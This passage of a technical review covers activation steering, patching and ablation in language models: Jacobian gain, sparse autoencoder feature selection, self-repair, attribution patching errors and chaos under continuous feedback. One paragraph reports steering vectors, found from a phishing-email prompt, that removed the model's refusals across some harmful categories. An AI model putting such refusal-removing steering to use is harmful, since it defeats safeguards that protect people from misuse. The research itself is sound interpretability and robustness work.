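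Neither Billa nor Fan and colleagues compare the steering vector's gain on each unsteered prompt with the later effect of steering. They also don't make this comparison for each prompt's Lyapunov exponent, or for the overlap between v and the prompt's leading singular vectors. One could test the gain fairly simply by computing J(x)v for a fixed vector v on a few hundred prompts, then measuring how well the length of J(x)v predicts the size of the effect and whether it predicts the sign at all. The ordinary gradient v·g(x) would be the natural baseline, since it takes just as little compute and has a sign.

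### Which sparse autoencoder features steer well?

Sparse autoencoders are convenient for this kind of prediction because each one supplies thousands of directions. Duan steered with 300 directions in each of four models and measured how consistently each one changed the logits across contexts, using the unsigned average cosine with the mean change. Duan then tried to predict this consistency, and the side effects on other features, from statistics available before steering, such as how close a direction lies to others in the autoencoder and how strongly it affects the logits when projected directly onto the vocabulary.

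Duan used the predictions to choose one group of features that should steer cleanly and another that shouldn't, and tested both on new contexts:

| Model | Consistency, predicted clean | Consistency, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The predictions identified more consistent features in the two small models but not in the two larger ones. In Llama, they did identify features with fewer side effects.

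The low consistency in the larger models matters at least as much as the predictions. If the changes in different contexts have about the same length, a cosine of 0.2 with the mean implies a cosine of at most about 0.04 between two contexts, so the same direction has almost unrelated effects on the full set of logits. Its effect on one score could still be consistent, because a score depends on only a few of more than 100,000 logits. The steering was also very weak. In Llama, the typical change was about 0.04 per logit, so rounding errors could have lowered the consistency if the model ran at 16-bit precision.

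Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, predict how strongly one must steer with a feature to make a model refuse more often. For each feature, they found the smallest of eight strengths that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. Features with many close neighbours in the autoencoder needed less strength. The rank correlation was strongest in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at −0.55, and much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at −0.16 to −0.27. They explain that adding one direction also activates its neighbours, which helps if the neighbours promote refusal too. Consistent with this, the neighbours of the features that needed the least strength were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of those that needed the most.

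This predictor can rank features but can't predict the strength each one needs. A cross-validated regression explained at most 7% of the variance in the required strength. The measures distinguished easy features from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82. (AUROC is the probability of ranking a random easy feature above a random hard one, so 0.5 is chance.) The correlation disappeared in layers near the end of Gemma-2-2B, and among features that responded at all in Qwen3-8B. Khan and colleagues tested only refusal and counted refusals by matching keywords, which caught 57.5% of the real ones.

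In one of their comparisons, on Gemma-2-2B, the change in refusal rate under a small perturbation (a strength of 1) predicted the required strength less well (−0.34) than the density of neighbours did (−0.44). A weak response at low strength is therefore an imperfect guide to the response at higher strengths, as one would expect if activations lie on plateaus. But a refusal rate from 100 prompts is also a coarse measure and may be too noisy to show small effects.

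### Steering along the directions with the highest gain

One can also use propagation to find a vector, rather than to predict whether a given vector will work. MELBO ("mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors") searches for a vector of fixed length at an early layer that changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. It needs no examples of the desired behaviour, so someone has to read the text the model then generates to find out what the vector does.

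For a very short vector, the change at the later layer is J(x)v, and the best direction is the one the Jacobian stretches most, its top right singular vector. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, steer with this direction and the next strongest ones. They find them by power iteration, which starts from a random vector and repeats

v ← JᵀJv / |JᵀJv|

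Each repetition multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. If the two largest singular values are 5 and 3, the ratio of the first component to the second grows by a factor of 25/9 each time, or about 165 after five repetitions. Automatic differentiation computes Jv and Jᵀu without building J, which has about 26 million entries in Qwen3-14B. To find several directions at once, the method starts from several vectors and keeps them at right angles. It takes about as much compute as 15 forward passes for each pair of layers.

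Ayyub and Strand compared this method with MELBO and difference-of-means steering in Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions about advanced AI risks. The singular vectors and MELBO both steered more strongly than the difference of means and transferred better between question sets. The singular vectors did nearly as well as MELBO on logit differences and slightly worse on generated text. Since MELBO accounts for nonlinear responses and singular vectors don't, a linear calculation evidently finds many of the useful directions, even if it can't predict the effect of a full-length steering vector.

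In another test, they computed Jacobians for a single prompt requesting a phishing email. Some of the resulting vectors stopped the model from refusing that prompt and also worked on some other categories of harmful request. This would be unlikely if every prompt had a completely unrelated set of high-gain directions. But the search covered every pair of layers, so it produced many candidate vectors, and the successful ones worked on only some categories. A stronger average steering effect also doesn't show that steering backfires on fewer prompts.

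Gain can't predict the sign of an intervention's effect. If v is a singular vector, so is −v, and both have the same gain. One may remove refusals while the other strengthens them, so the researcher has to try both to find out.

### Does an average Jacobian show that prompts respond alike?

Singular vectors from one prompt may be peculiar to that prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic average over many prompts instead. Their Jacobian lens takes the Jacobian from one layer to the last and averages it over 1,000 prompts, every token position t in them, and every later position t′:

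J̄ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

It then multiplies an activation by J̄ and converts the result into token probabilities as the model would. The output is a list of words that the activation makes the model likely to produce, now or later. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these lists include intermediate thoughts that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply, such as "halfway" while the model counts to five. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with how it uses that concept in that context.

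For every token in the vocabulary, the lens provides a vector, J̄ᵀ times the token's output vector. If we ignore the final normalization, this is the average sensitivity vector for that token's logit. Its dot product with v gives the average first-order effect of steering over the corpus, but not the spread around that average. In the example where four in five inputs had the sensitivity vector (2, 1) and the rest had (−2, 1), the average is (1.2, 1). This correctly predicts a mean effect of 1.2 for v = (1, 0), but doesn't show that v backfires on a fifth of the inputs.

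So if the lens produces sensible words on new prompts, the responses must have something in common, but they can still differ greatly. Suppose the response to a perturbation is a shared part of length 1 plus a part of length 10 that points in a random direction on each prompt. Averaging over 1,000 prompts shrinks the random part to about 10/√1,000, or 0.3, which is less than a third of the shared part's length. But on any one prompt, the shared part makes up only about 1% of the response's squared length. Gurnee and colleagues found the lens noisy and mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model, where the shared part may be even smaller.

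Ostrow and colleagues make this exact. For any direction v of length 1,

|J̄v| = average response length × lag coherence × context coherence

Lag coherence measures how well responses at different later tokens agree in direction, as context coherence does for responses in different contexts. In the lens, a direction with an average response of 10 and a combined coherence of 0.2 ranks equally with one that has a response of 2 and perfect coherence, although the second is far better for steering. Context coherence should therefore be checked separately. If all responses have the same length and lie along one line, with a share p of them pointing backward, context coherence is 1 − 2p. Even at a value of 0.9, one context in twenty would then respond in the opposite direction.

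More coherent directions also tend to have larger responses. The leading directions of the average Jacobian were more coherent than random ones and had larger responses. They are promising candidates for steering vectors that transfer across inputs, but Ostrow and colleagues didn't steer with them.

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) raise a different concern in *How to track your tangent space*. Natural activations occupy only a small part of activation space, and they describe this part as a curved surface called the activation manifold. A perturbation can move an activation along the surface, toward others that might occur naturally, or it can move the activation off the surface. They estimated the directions along the surface from neighbouring activations and from how changes to the input tokens would move the activation. Then they built a version of the lens from these directions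 alone.

It performed much worse than the original. In the middle and late layers, the Jacobians restricted to the surface largely cancelled when averaged. If this happens because contexts respond in opposite ways to natural variation, steering vectors are less likely to transfer, since they come from differences between natural activations. But the surface also points in different directions at different activations, so each prompt contributes to only some directions of the average. This could weaken the signal even if all prompts responded alike.

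The original lens therefore depends heavily on how the model responds to perturbations that leave the surface. Mackey and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, one can change these responses freely without affecting the model's behaviour on natural inputs. They also trained a small add-on to a model's weights that removed concepts from the lens's output but left the model's own outputs the same. Steering vectors often push activations off the surface too. Two models could therefore give identical answers to every ordinary prompt but react differently to the same steering vector, and a predictor based only on their ordinary activations and outputs would make the same prediction for both.

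## When does a patching result carry over to other inputs and contexts?

Steering vectors often produce activations that no natural prompt would produce. Patching avoids this because it inserts an activation from a real run on another prompt, the donor. But the rest of the network is still processing the original prompt, and the combination may never occur naturally. This kind of mismatch is why Shih and colleagues' one-layer patch recovered less than 2% of the effect.

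Nadaf tested whether a result holds on new prompts by patching between templates. A result can also fail on the same prompt once another component has changed. Researchers usually measure components one at a time and combine the measurements into a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. This assumes that each component's effect stays the same when the others change. The two problems are related because a new prompt changes the output of nearly every component.

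### The same component in two contexts

Much of the evidence comes from the indirect object identification task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Earlier researchers traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. Name Mover heads write one of the names into the output. S-Inhibition heads turn the Name Movers' attention away from the name that occurs twice.

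Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much a head's effect depends on the rest of the network. They paired 1,000 prompts with corrupted versions in which no name appears twice. For each head, they compared noising (its corrupted output in the clean run) with denoising (its clean output in the corrupted run). The two effects differ by

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

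where Y is the score, the first entry describes the rest of the network and the second describes the head. One Name Mover head raised the score by 2.58 when they inserted its clean output into the corrupted run, but replacing that output in the clean run cost only 0.29. The head's contribution was therefore about nine times as large in one context as in the other.

The sign of an effect can also change. Ablating a component means replacing its normal output, for example with zeros, an average or its output on another prompt. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated too.

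Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction equals δ_M · H̄ δ_R, where δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_R is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is an average matrix of second derivatives. The interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly, and it tends to be small if the two prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically for subject-verb agreement (rank correlation 0.996), where the prompts differ in one word. For indirect objects, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was 0.15.

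Patching between similar prompts therefore gives more consistent results, but it misses components that respond to what the prompts share. When the prompts differ by swapped names, for example, both contain a repeated name, so the heads that detect the repetition drop out of the ranking. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a component can also look important only because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier components. Its patching result would then carry over only to prompts where those earlier components play the same role.

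### What patching one component at a time can't detect

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head's measured effect stays the same after one upstream head has changed. Let A be the upstream head and B the downstream one. The table gives invented scores for two networks:

| Output of A | Output of B | Network 1 | Network 2 | How to get there |
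|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 3.0 | 3.0 | No patch |
| Clean | Replaced | 1.0 | 1.0 | Patch B |
| Replaced | Recomputed | 2.0 | 2.0 | Patch A |
| Replaced | Held clean | 2.5 | 2.5 | Patch A, hold B |
| Replaced | Replaced | 0.5 | 2.0 | Patch both |

When A is clean, replacing B's output lowers the score by 2 in both networks. When A has changed, the same replacement still lowers the score by 2 in the first network, but only by 0.5 in the second. Patching one head at a time can't distinguish the networks, since it covers only the first three rows. When the experimenter patches A alone, B computes a new output, so the result shows neither of the last two rows.

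The four-point transport contrast measures the difference directly:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Here u and v are replacement outputs for A and B, and 0 is the clean output. The contrast is zero in the first network and 2.0 − 2.5 − 1.0 + 3.0 = 1.5 in the second. It has the same form as Vaidyanathan and colleagues' interaction, but only one other component changes rather than the whole context.

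Suppose a single number summarizes each head's output, and B responds linearly to A, so that b = ma + c. Then one could add any multiple of

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

to the formula for the score without changing a single-head result. The first factor is zero when A has its clean value a₀, and the second is zero when B recomputes. A cubic formula in two variables has 10 coefficients. Patching one head at a time gives data along two crossing lines, which determine at most 7 combinations of them (four per line, less one for the shared point). That leaves 30% of the possibilities undetermined. With five components, the data determine 16 of 56, which leaves 71.4%.

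Which terms can go undetected also depends on the connection between the heads. If it passes through a normalization step instead of being linear, only terms of degree five or higher can go undetected, and if it passes through a softmax, no polynomial term can. In real models, the recorded outputs also scatter around any fitted line, so Kadu and colleagues never found complete blindness among cubic formulas. But in 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the interaction they predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when they patched both components.

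They then measured the contrast between S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers in GPT-2 small, using 12 pairs of heads on three prompts, with 256 combinations of replacement outputs for each. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size, or 0.007 logits. Individual combinations deviated more, with a median worst case of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts from eight templates met both of its criteria for a small contrast in every template.

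The replication's relative criterion is looser than it appears from the 2.62% figure, because it compares the contrast with the full range of the Name Mover's effect. In the first experiment, that range was about 6.5 times the typical effect. At that ratio, the template medians of 0.52% to 0.88% of the range would be roughly 3% to 6% of the typical effect.

The comparison with control heads is also unresolved. The controls were early heads with no known role in the task, and most of their contrasts were too close to rounding error to measure reliably. The preregistered rule required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues treat the whole result as exploratory.

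The most important limitation is that the experiment set the Name Mover's output to chosen values. S-Inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, so setting the output directly removed this pathway. The experiment shows that the later layers combine the two outputs almost additively, but it doesn't show that the Name Mover's output would stay the same if the S-Inhibition output changed. The result is also compatible with the ninefold difference in the other experiment, which changed the whole context instead of one head.

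### Attribution patching

Attribution patching is the first-order shortcut to exact patching. In terms of the Jacobian and the score's gradient w at a later layer, its estimate is

w · J(x)(h′ − h)

It therefore propagates the patch through the later layers with the Jacobian for that input. This applies ideas from signal propagation directly to patching, and the errors show how well a linear response describes patches of realistic size.

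Zhang and Wang found that the error depends on how the later layers respond, not on the nonlinearity of the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the individual neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature made it much worse. They had more success with the network's second derivative along the patch, either in one calculation or in five smaller steps. The table shows the average error for the five most important components, relative to the range of true effects:

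| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Smooth curvature seems to explain most of the error on the indirect object task in GPT-2 and Llama, but little of the error on factual completion. The factual prompts differed by a random token, a less natural change than swapping two names. One possible explanation is that the score jumped somewhere along the patch, as it does at the edge of an activation plateau. A few steps could easily miss such a jump.

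Attention can also make the estimate miss an effect completely. The first-order change from raising a token's attention score is proportional to the attention the token already receives. If it receives 0.1%, the estimate is close to zero, but raising its score by 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) would give it about half of the attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses this problem but finds that patches of whole activations kept 90% of their effect when the attention weights were frozen, so the problem may matter for only some patches.

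Normalization was another suspected source of error in attribution patching. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared ordinary GPT-2 small with a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, and attribution patching was no more accurate in the version without LayerNorm.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that attribution patching tends to misestimate the same component in the same way on different prompts of a task. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error. On factual completion in two Qwen models, corrections learned from a few prompts reduced the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79%. So at least part of the nonlinear response is common to many inputs. The corrections apply only to average effects, not to individual prompts.

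### Self-repair

A network can also compensate for part of a change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that after one attention layer was ablated, another often compensated. It also reports that late feed-forward blocks normally reduce the logit of the most likely token. Compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, so dropout alone can't explain it.

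In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much later components compensate when a single attention head is ablated on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. If the direct effect is 0.5 but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3.

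Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing an apparently helpful head improved the prediction. In propagation terms, the later layers damped the change on some inputs and reversed its effect on others.

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalization. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalization step enlarges everything that remains. If the normalization divisor falls from S to S′, then

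change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and the resulting change in normalization multiplies the remaining logit by S/S′ = 1.02. A logit of 15 then falls by only 0.21, while a logit of 5 falls by 0.41, so the same small change in normalization repairs much more of the damage on the first input. Another part of the repair has been traced to a small number of feed-forward neurons, but these neurons differ between prompts.

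Later work suggests that some of this compensation occurs even without an intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families. The average cosine between their outputs was about −0.2. When they doubled one layer's output, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly.

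They used the Jacobian to see which directions the next layer cancels. Let J be that layer's Jacobian without the skip connection. If a unit vector v has v·Jv = −1, the layer removes the whole component along v of a perturbation in that direction. Among the 50 most important directions in the previous layer's output, many had values near −1, while others had values near +0.5, which means the next layer reinforced them. Uniform damping would not produce this split. But v·Jv depends only on the symmetric part of J and leaves out any response at right angles to v. Given the strong non-normality that Fernando and Guitchounts found, a perturbation whose component along v is cancelled may still leave a sizeable perturbation in other directions.

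The cancellation also varies with the input. In Llama 3.1 8B, it occurred in about 12 pairs of adjacent layers on newline tokens, but in fewer than 8 on the word "sustainability". It became more common later in long texts. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering might work better along directions that the next layer doesn't cancel, but they haven't tested this.

They found no such cancellation in GPT-2, so cancellation can't explain the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the direct contribution of one of these heads rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the Name Movers were removed. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads most like Name Movers had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were present.

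### The size of an ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair looks irregular partly because ablation changes different prompts by different amounts. They studied judgments of true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect. They paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer and defined the dose of an intervention on a neuron as

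λ = (new value − midpoint of the pair) / (half the difference between the pair)

The dose is 1 at the neuron's original value and −1 at its value on the partner prompt. Setting the neuron to zero can then have very different meanings, as these invented values show:

| Value on the prompt | Value on its partner | Dose when set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 4 | −5 |

In the first row, setting the neuron to zero removes the signal that distinguishes the two answers. In the second, it reverses the signal, and in the third it pushes the neuron far beyond either natural value.

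For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution of 68 of the 81 later directions tested was nearly linear in λ. Of these, 52 had a negative slope. They normally oppose the main signal, so weakening that signal also weakens their opposition. This can look like repair without any component detecting damage or switching on. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the effect, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, perhaps because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

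The straight lines are averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, so individual prompts may have different slopes. Varying doses could explain some of the unevenness in self-repair, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Self-repair is a common explanation when patching a component has a large effect but ablating it doesn't. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that the two methods can disagree without any repair. If the score is the sum of the components' contributions, and a component contributes c_A on the donor prompt and c_B on the prompt under study, then patching changes the score by c_A − c_B, whereas ablation changes it by −c_B.

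Suppose two components each contribute 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the other prompt, and nothing else contributes. The second prompt then has a score of −1. Patching either component raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer, while ablating either one raises it only to −0.5 and leaves the answer unchanged. This happens in a completely linear model, so a disagreement between patching and ablation is not by itself evidence of self-repair or a nonlinear response. A patching result also depends on the donor, even if the component and the prompt stay the same.

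An additive model is inexact for real components because an attention head also changes the input to the feed-forward block in its own layer. Khemais derives a correction for this from the block's Jacobian, with an error that grows as the square of the removed output when the curvature is bounded. In small transformers trained on a synthetic task, the additive model made worse predictions when the correction was larger (rank correlation −0.83 over 39 ablations). The first 14 ablations seemed to show a cutoff between good and bad predictions, but the other 25 did not.

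### What average gain could have foreseen

A theory of random networks could have predicted some of these results. Sufficiently small changes combine almost additively in any smooth network, and one attention head usually contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so the small transport contrast is not surprising. The theory can also estimate the effect of normalization. In a random 12-layer network whose 24 attention and feed-forward blocks add outputs of equal length at right angles to one another, removing one block's output shortens the residual stream vector by about 2%. Normalization then scales up the remaining outputs by about 2%, if we ignore changes in the later blocks.

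No one could have predicted the systematic compensation from average gain, because random layers respond on average at right angles to a perturbation and so don't tend to cancel it. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent cancellation between adjacent layers after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear by 21%. Average gain also doesn't show which components interact, since it describes a typical perturbation rather than the output of a particular head.

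Ahmad and colleagues used the trained weights to measure how closely the direction an important neuron writes to matches the direction a later component reads from. This predicted the strength of the coupling between them fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across four models. But the measure has no sign, so it can't distinguish a component that opposes the signal from one that reinforces it.

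## What does this mean for controlling behaviour reliably?

A steering vector can have a clearly positive average effect and still be unreliable. Suppose its effects across inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean one standard deviation above zero. The vector would then shift behaviour the wrong way on about 16% of inputs, even though the average effect in a test on 1,000 inputs would be about 32 standard errors above zero.

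| Mean effect, in standard deviations | Inputs that move the wrong way |
|---|---|
| 0.43 | 33% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

If the effects in Braun's experiments were normally distributed, the first row would match the finding that about a third of questions are anti-steerable. Steering harder doesn't reduce this share as long as the response is linear, because it multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. The share falls only if the effects become more alike or if we stop steering the inputs that would move the wrong way.

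*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) counts the responses that changed in each direction. Steering a model toward admitting that it couldn't answer raised the number of abstentions from 132 to 316 out of 400 questions. The model switched from answering to abstaining on 197 questions and from abstaining to answering on 13. Those 13 are 3% of all questions, but about 10% of the 132 on which the model already abstained, which are the only ones that could switch to an answer. With so few questions, the true reversal rate among them could plausibly be from 6% to 16%.

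### From one token to a whole reply

These figures concern single answers. In a longer reply, a small early effect can change everything after it.

Jaca and colleagues studied this with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely token. As in their measurements across layers, they made tiny random changes to a prompt's embeddings, then compared the resulting texts. In about 90% of pairs, the two texts began identically. During that stretch, the runs differed only in their activations, and the difference sometimes shrank. Once the runs chose different tokens, they separated quickly. An exponential curve usually fits such a jump poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also report the number of tokens before the texts first differ, which is a more robust measure of sensitivity than a Lyapunov exponent.

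They then limited how far back each token could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they again never diverged, because the model generated enough tokens that were the same in both texts to push the perturbed prompt out of the window. With long windows, the prompt stayed in view and the texts diverged after a delay. How long a perturbation matters therefore depends on both how much each layer amplifies it and whether later tokens can still attend to it.

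Researchers usually add a steering vector at every new token, so it stays active throughout the reply, but it can still change the text abruptly. The same shift in logits changes the next token only where the top token's lead is small. Once a token changes, the rest of the reply continues from different text, so the first-order formula no longer compares steered and unsteered runs on the same input.

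A steered reply can also return to its original topic. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, when steered off topic, sometimes broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and went back to the original question while the steering was still active. Disabling 26 sparse autoencoder features reduced these corrections by 25%. Self-correction limits how well a classifier can predict the rest of a reply from its first few tokens.

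Random sampling makes failures on individual prompts harder to measure. Suppose steering raises the chance of the desired behaviour from 40% to 60% on every prompt, so no prompt is anti-steerable. With one unsteered and one steered reply per prompt, the behaviour will still appear only in the unsteered reply on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of prompts. Steering will seem to have backfired on those prompts, and only repeated sampling can show that it didn't.

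### Models that feed back continuous states

Some recent methods don't choose a token at each step. Instead, they feed the model the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. This creates a loop in which even the smallest difference can persist. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, analysed such a loop with a fixed prompt followed by a single vector, which the model replaces at every step. When input and output use the same embeddings, the derivative of one step is

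(1/T) · C · J

where T is the sampling temperature, J is the Jacobian from the fed-back vector to the final activation, and C is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities. C is large when several tokens with dissimilar embeddings compete, and close to zero when one token dominates.

The loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, depending on the temperature and steering strength, in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Jones compared chaotic loops with nearly unsteered ones at the same temperature. In the chaotic loops, the readout, which converts the final activation into the next input, contributed 2.58 more per step to the logarithmic growth of a perturbation, which multiplies its growth by about 13. The layers' contribution hardly differed (−0.07).

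Jones then combined one factor from the steered model with the other from the unsteered model, using the same recorded states. The steered readout raised the growth rate by 0.81 per step, while the steered layers lowered it by 0.49. In Qwen2.5-7B, the readout's effect was smaller (0.23) and not clearly different from zero. So, at least in the small model, most of the growth that steering added came from competition between tokens. A gain measured from the steered layer to the final activation would not include this contribution.

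The growth rate over many steps was also hard to infer from single steps. Multiplying the largest possible stretch at each step gave the right sign for the long-run exponent in only 13 of 24 loops. The most stretched directions don't line up from one step to the next, as in Farid's measurements across layers. Treating 16 steps as one block gave the right sign in 22 of the 24.

Chaos also depended on the prompt. Jones mapped the same range of steering strengths and temperatures for 19 prompts and found chaos in 5.9% to 14.9% of settings. But the chaotic settings for the other prompts overlapped with those for the main prompt by only 1% to 37%. A strength that makes the loop stable on one prompt can therefore make it chaotic on another. The meaning of the vector seemed to matter little, since random vectors of the same length produced at least as much chaos.

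The loop only loosely resembles ordinary generation, which keeps the whole text as context and where choosing a single token removes any difference too small to affect the choice. As the temperature approaches zero, the loop becomes greedy decoding with a memory of just one token after the prompt. Jones also checked whether chaos in the loop predicts errors in ordinary sampling. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts with chaotic loops, but the gap disappeared after controlling for problem difficulty.

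Processing a prompt alongside different requests slightly changes the rounding in its calculations. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed 21% of answers to school mathematics problems with continuous feedback, but only 2.3% with ordinary greedy decoding. In three reasoning models that sampled ordinary tokens, it changed 10% to 22% of answers, nearly always on problems where the model had reached its length limit. Researchers who count changed answers after steering should therefore first count how many change without it.

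### Choosing the layer

Adding a vector at the wrong layer may also make it fail. To choose a layer, the LayerNavigator method scores each one by separation and directional agreement, the two properties of the training activations that Braun used to predict steerability. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested whether this choice is robust to small changes to the training questions, such as synonyms and misspellings. They used five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters and six sets of questions about personality and goals.

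According to their abstract, the chosen layer shifted by up to 17 positions, but their detailed results include larger shifts. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the average shift was 20 positions for vectors defined as the direction of greatest variation in the activations. For difference-of-means vectors, the average shifts in the three models with detailed results were between 0.7 and 6.7 positions.

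A large shift can be harmless. If two distant layers have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, but steering may work about equally well at both. So Le and Le tried every layer to find the best one. In most cases, the changed questions moved LayerNavigator's choice further from that layer. But in the largest model, the choice was sometimes more than 20 layers away even with the original questions. Like Braun's predictors, the score leaves out how later layers respond, so it can miss the best layer even when the wording stays the same.

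Le and Le also reworded the test questions while keeping the vector and layer fixed. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward conscientiousness raised the score on 90% of the original questions but only 41% of the reworded ones. They chose the rewordings to make the desired answer as unlikely as possible, so this is a worst case rather than the effect to expect from ordinary typing errors.

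The paper's claim that steering weakened on nearly every input is too strong. In the detailed results, it weakened on between 45% and 98% of inputs, and on only 50% to 70% in the largest model. We would expect 50% if rewording made the effect larger or smaller at random. Some of the attacks also had little to do with steering. On the conscientiousness questions, the attack changed the largest model's own answer. The model gave the desired answer a probability of 0.94 without steering and about the same with it, and rewording reduced this to about 0.14.

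### Matching the strength to the input

The simplest correction is for the length of the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steers with

h_new = h + α · |h| · v/|v|

so α = 0.1 always adds a vector one-tenth as long as the activation. Such scaling compensates for the growth of the residual stream across layers. It can also make effects more even across inputs. If the score depended only on an activation's direction, doubling the activation's length would halve its sensitivity vector, and a fixed steering vector would have half the effect. Scaling the vector to the activation would restore the full effect. This is the remedy most closely related to signal propagation theory, in which later layers respond to a perturbation's relative size. But it can't help on inputs where the vector points the wrong way.

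Strength also has an upper limit. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* suggests finding the strength at which the output breaks down, then choosing the most effective lower strength that keeps the loss of text quality within a set limit. It leaves rules for individual prompts to future work. An informal experiment, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, found that the range of workable strengths was narrower in larger models, which would make it harder to find one strength that works for all prompts.

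Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, calculate a strength for each activation. They train a linear probe w to predict the model's error from the activation h. If the predicted error w·h is above a threshold α, they add the shortest vector that lowers it to α:

v = ((α − w·h) / |w|²) · w

The method adds nothing to an activation whose predicted error is already below the threshold α. If α is 0.4, an activation with a predicted error of 0.7 gets a push three times as strong as one with a predicted error of 0.5. This prevents unnecessary steering, but it relies on the actual error falling along with the predicted error. On an input where the push raises the actual error instead, a higher predicted error would do more damage because the push would be stronger.

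Their method, MERA, therefore includes a second safeguard. It tries ten thresholds on labelled questions and steers only if one of them improves accuracy by more than √(log(2K/δ) / 2N), where K is the number of thresholds, N the number of questions and δ the accepted risk of error. Otherwise it does not steer on that task at all. With δ = 0.01, the margin is about 12 percentage points for 250 questions and 6 points for 1,000. Detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 9,500 labelled questions. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The change in accuracy on one question can range from −1 to 1, and for that range the inequality requires a margin twice as large, so the stated guarantee seems too strong.

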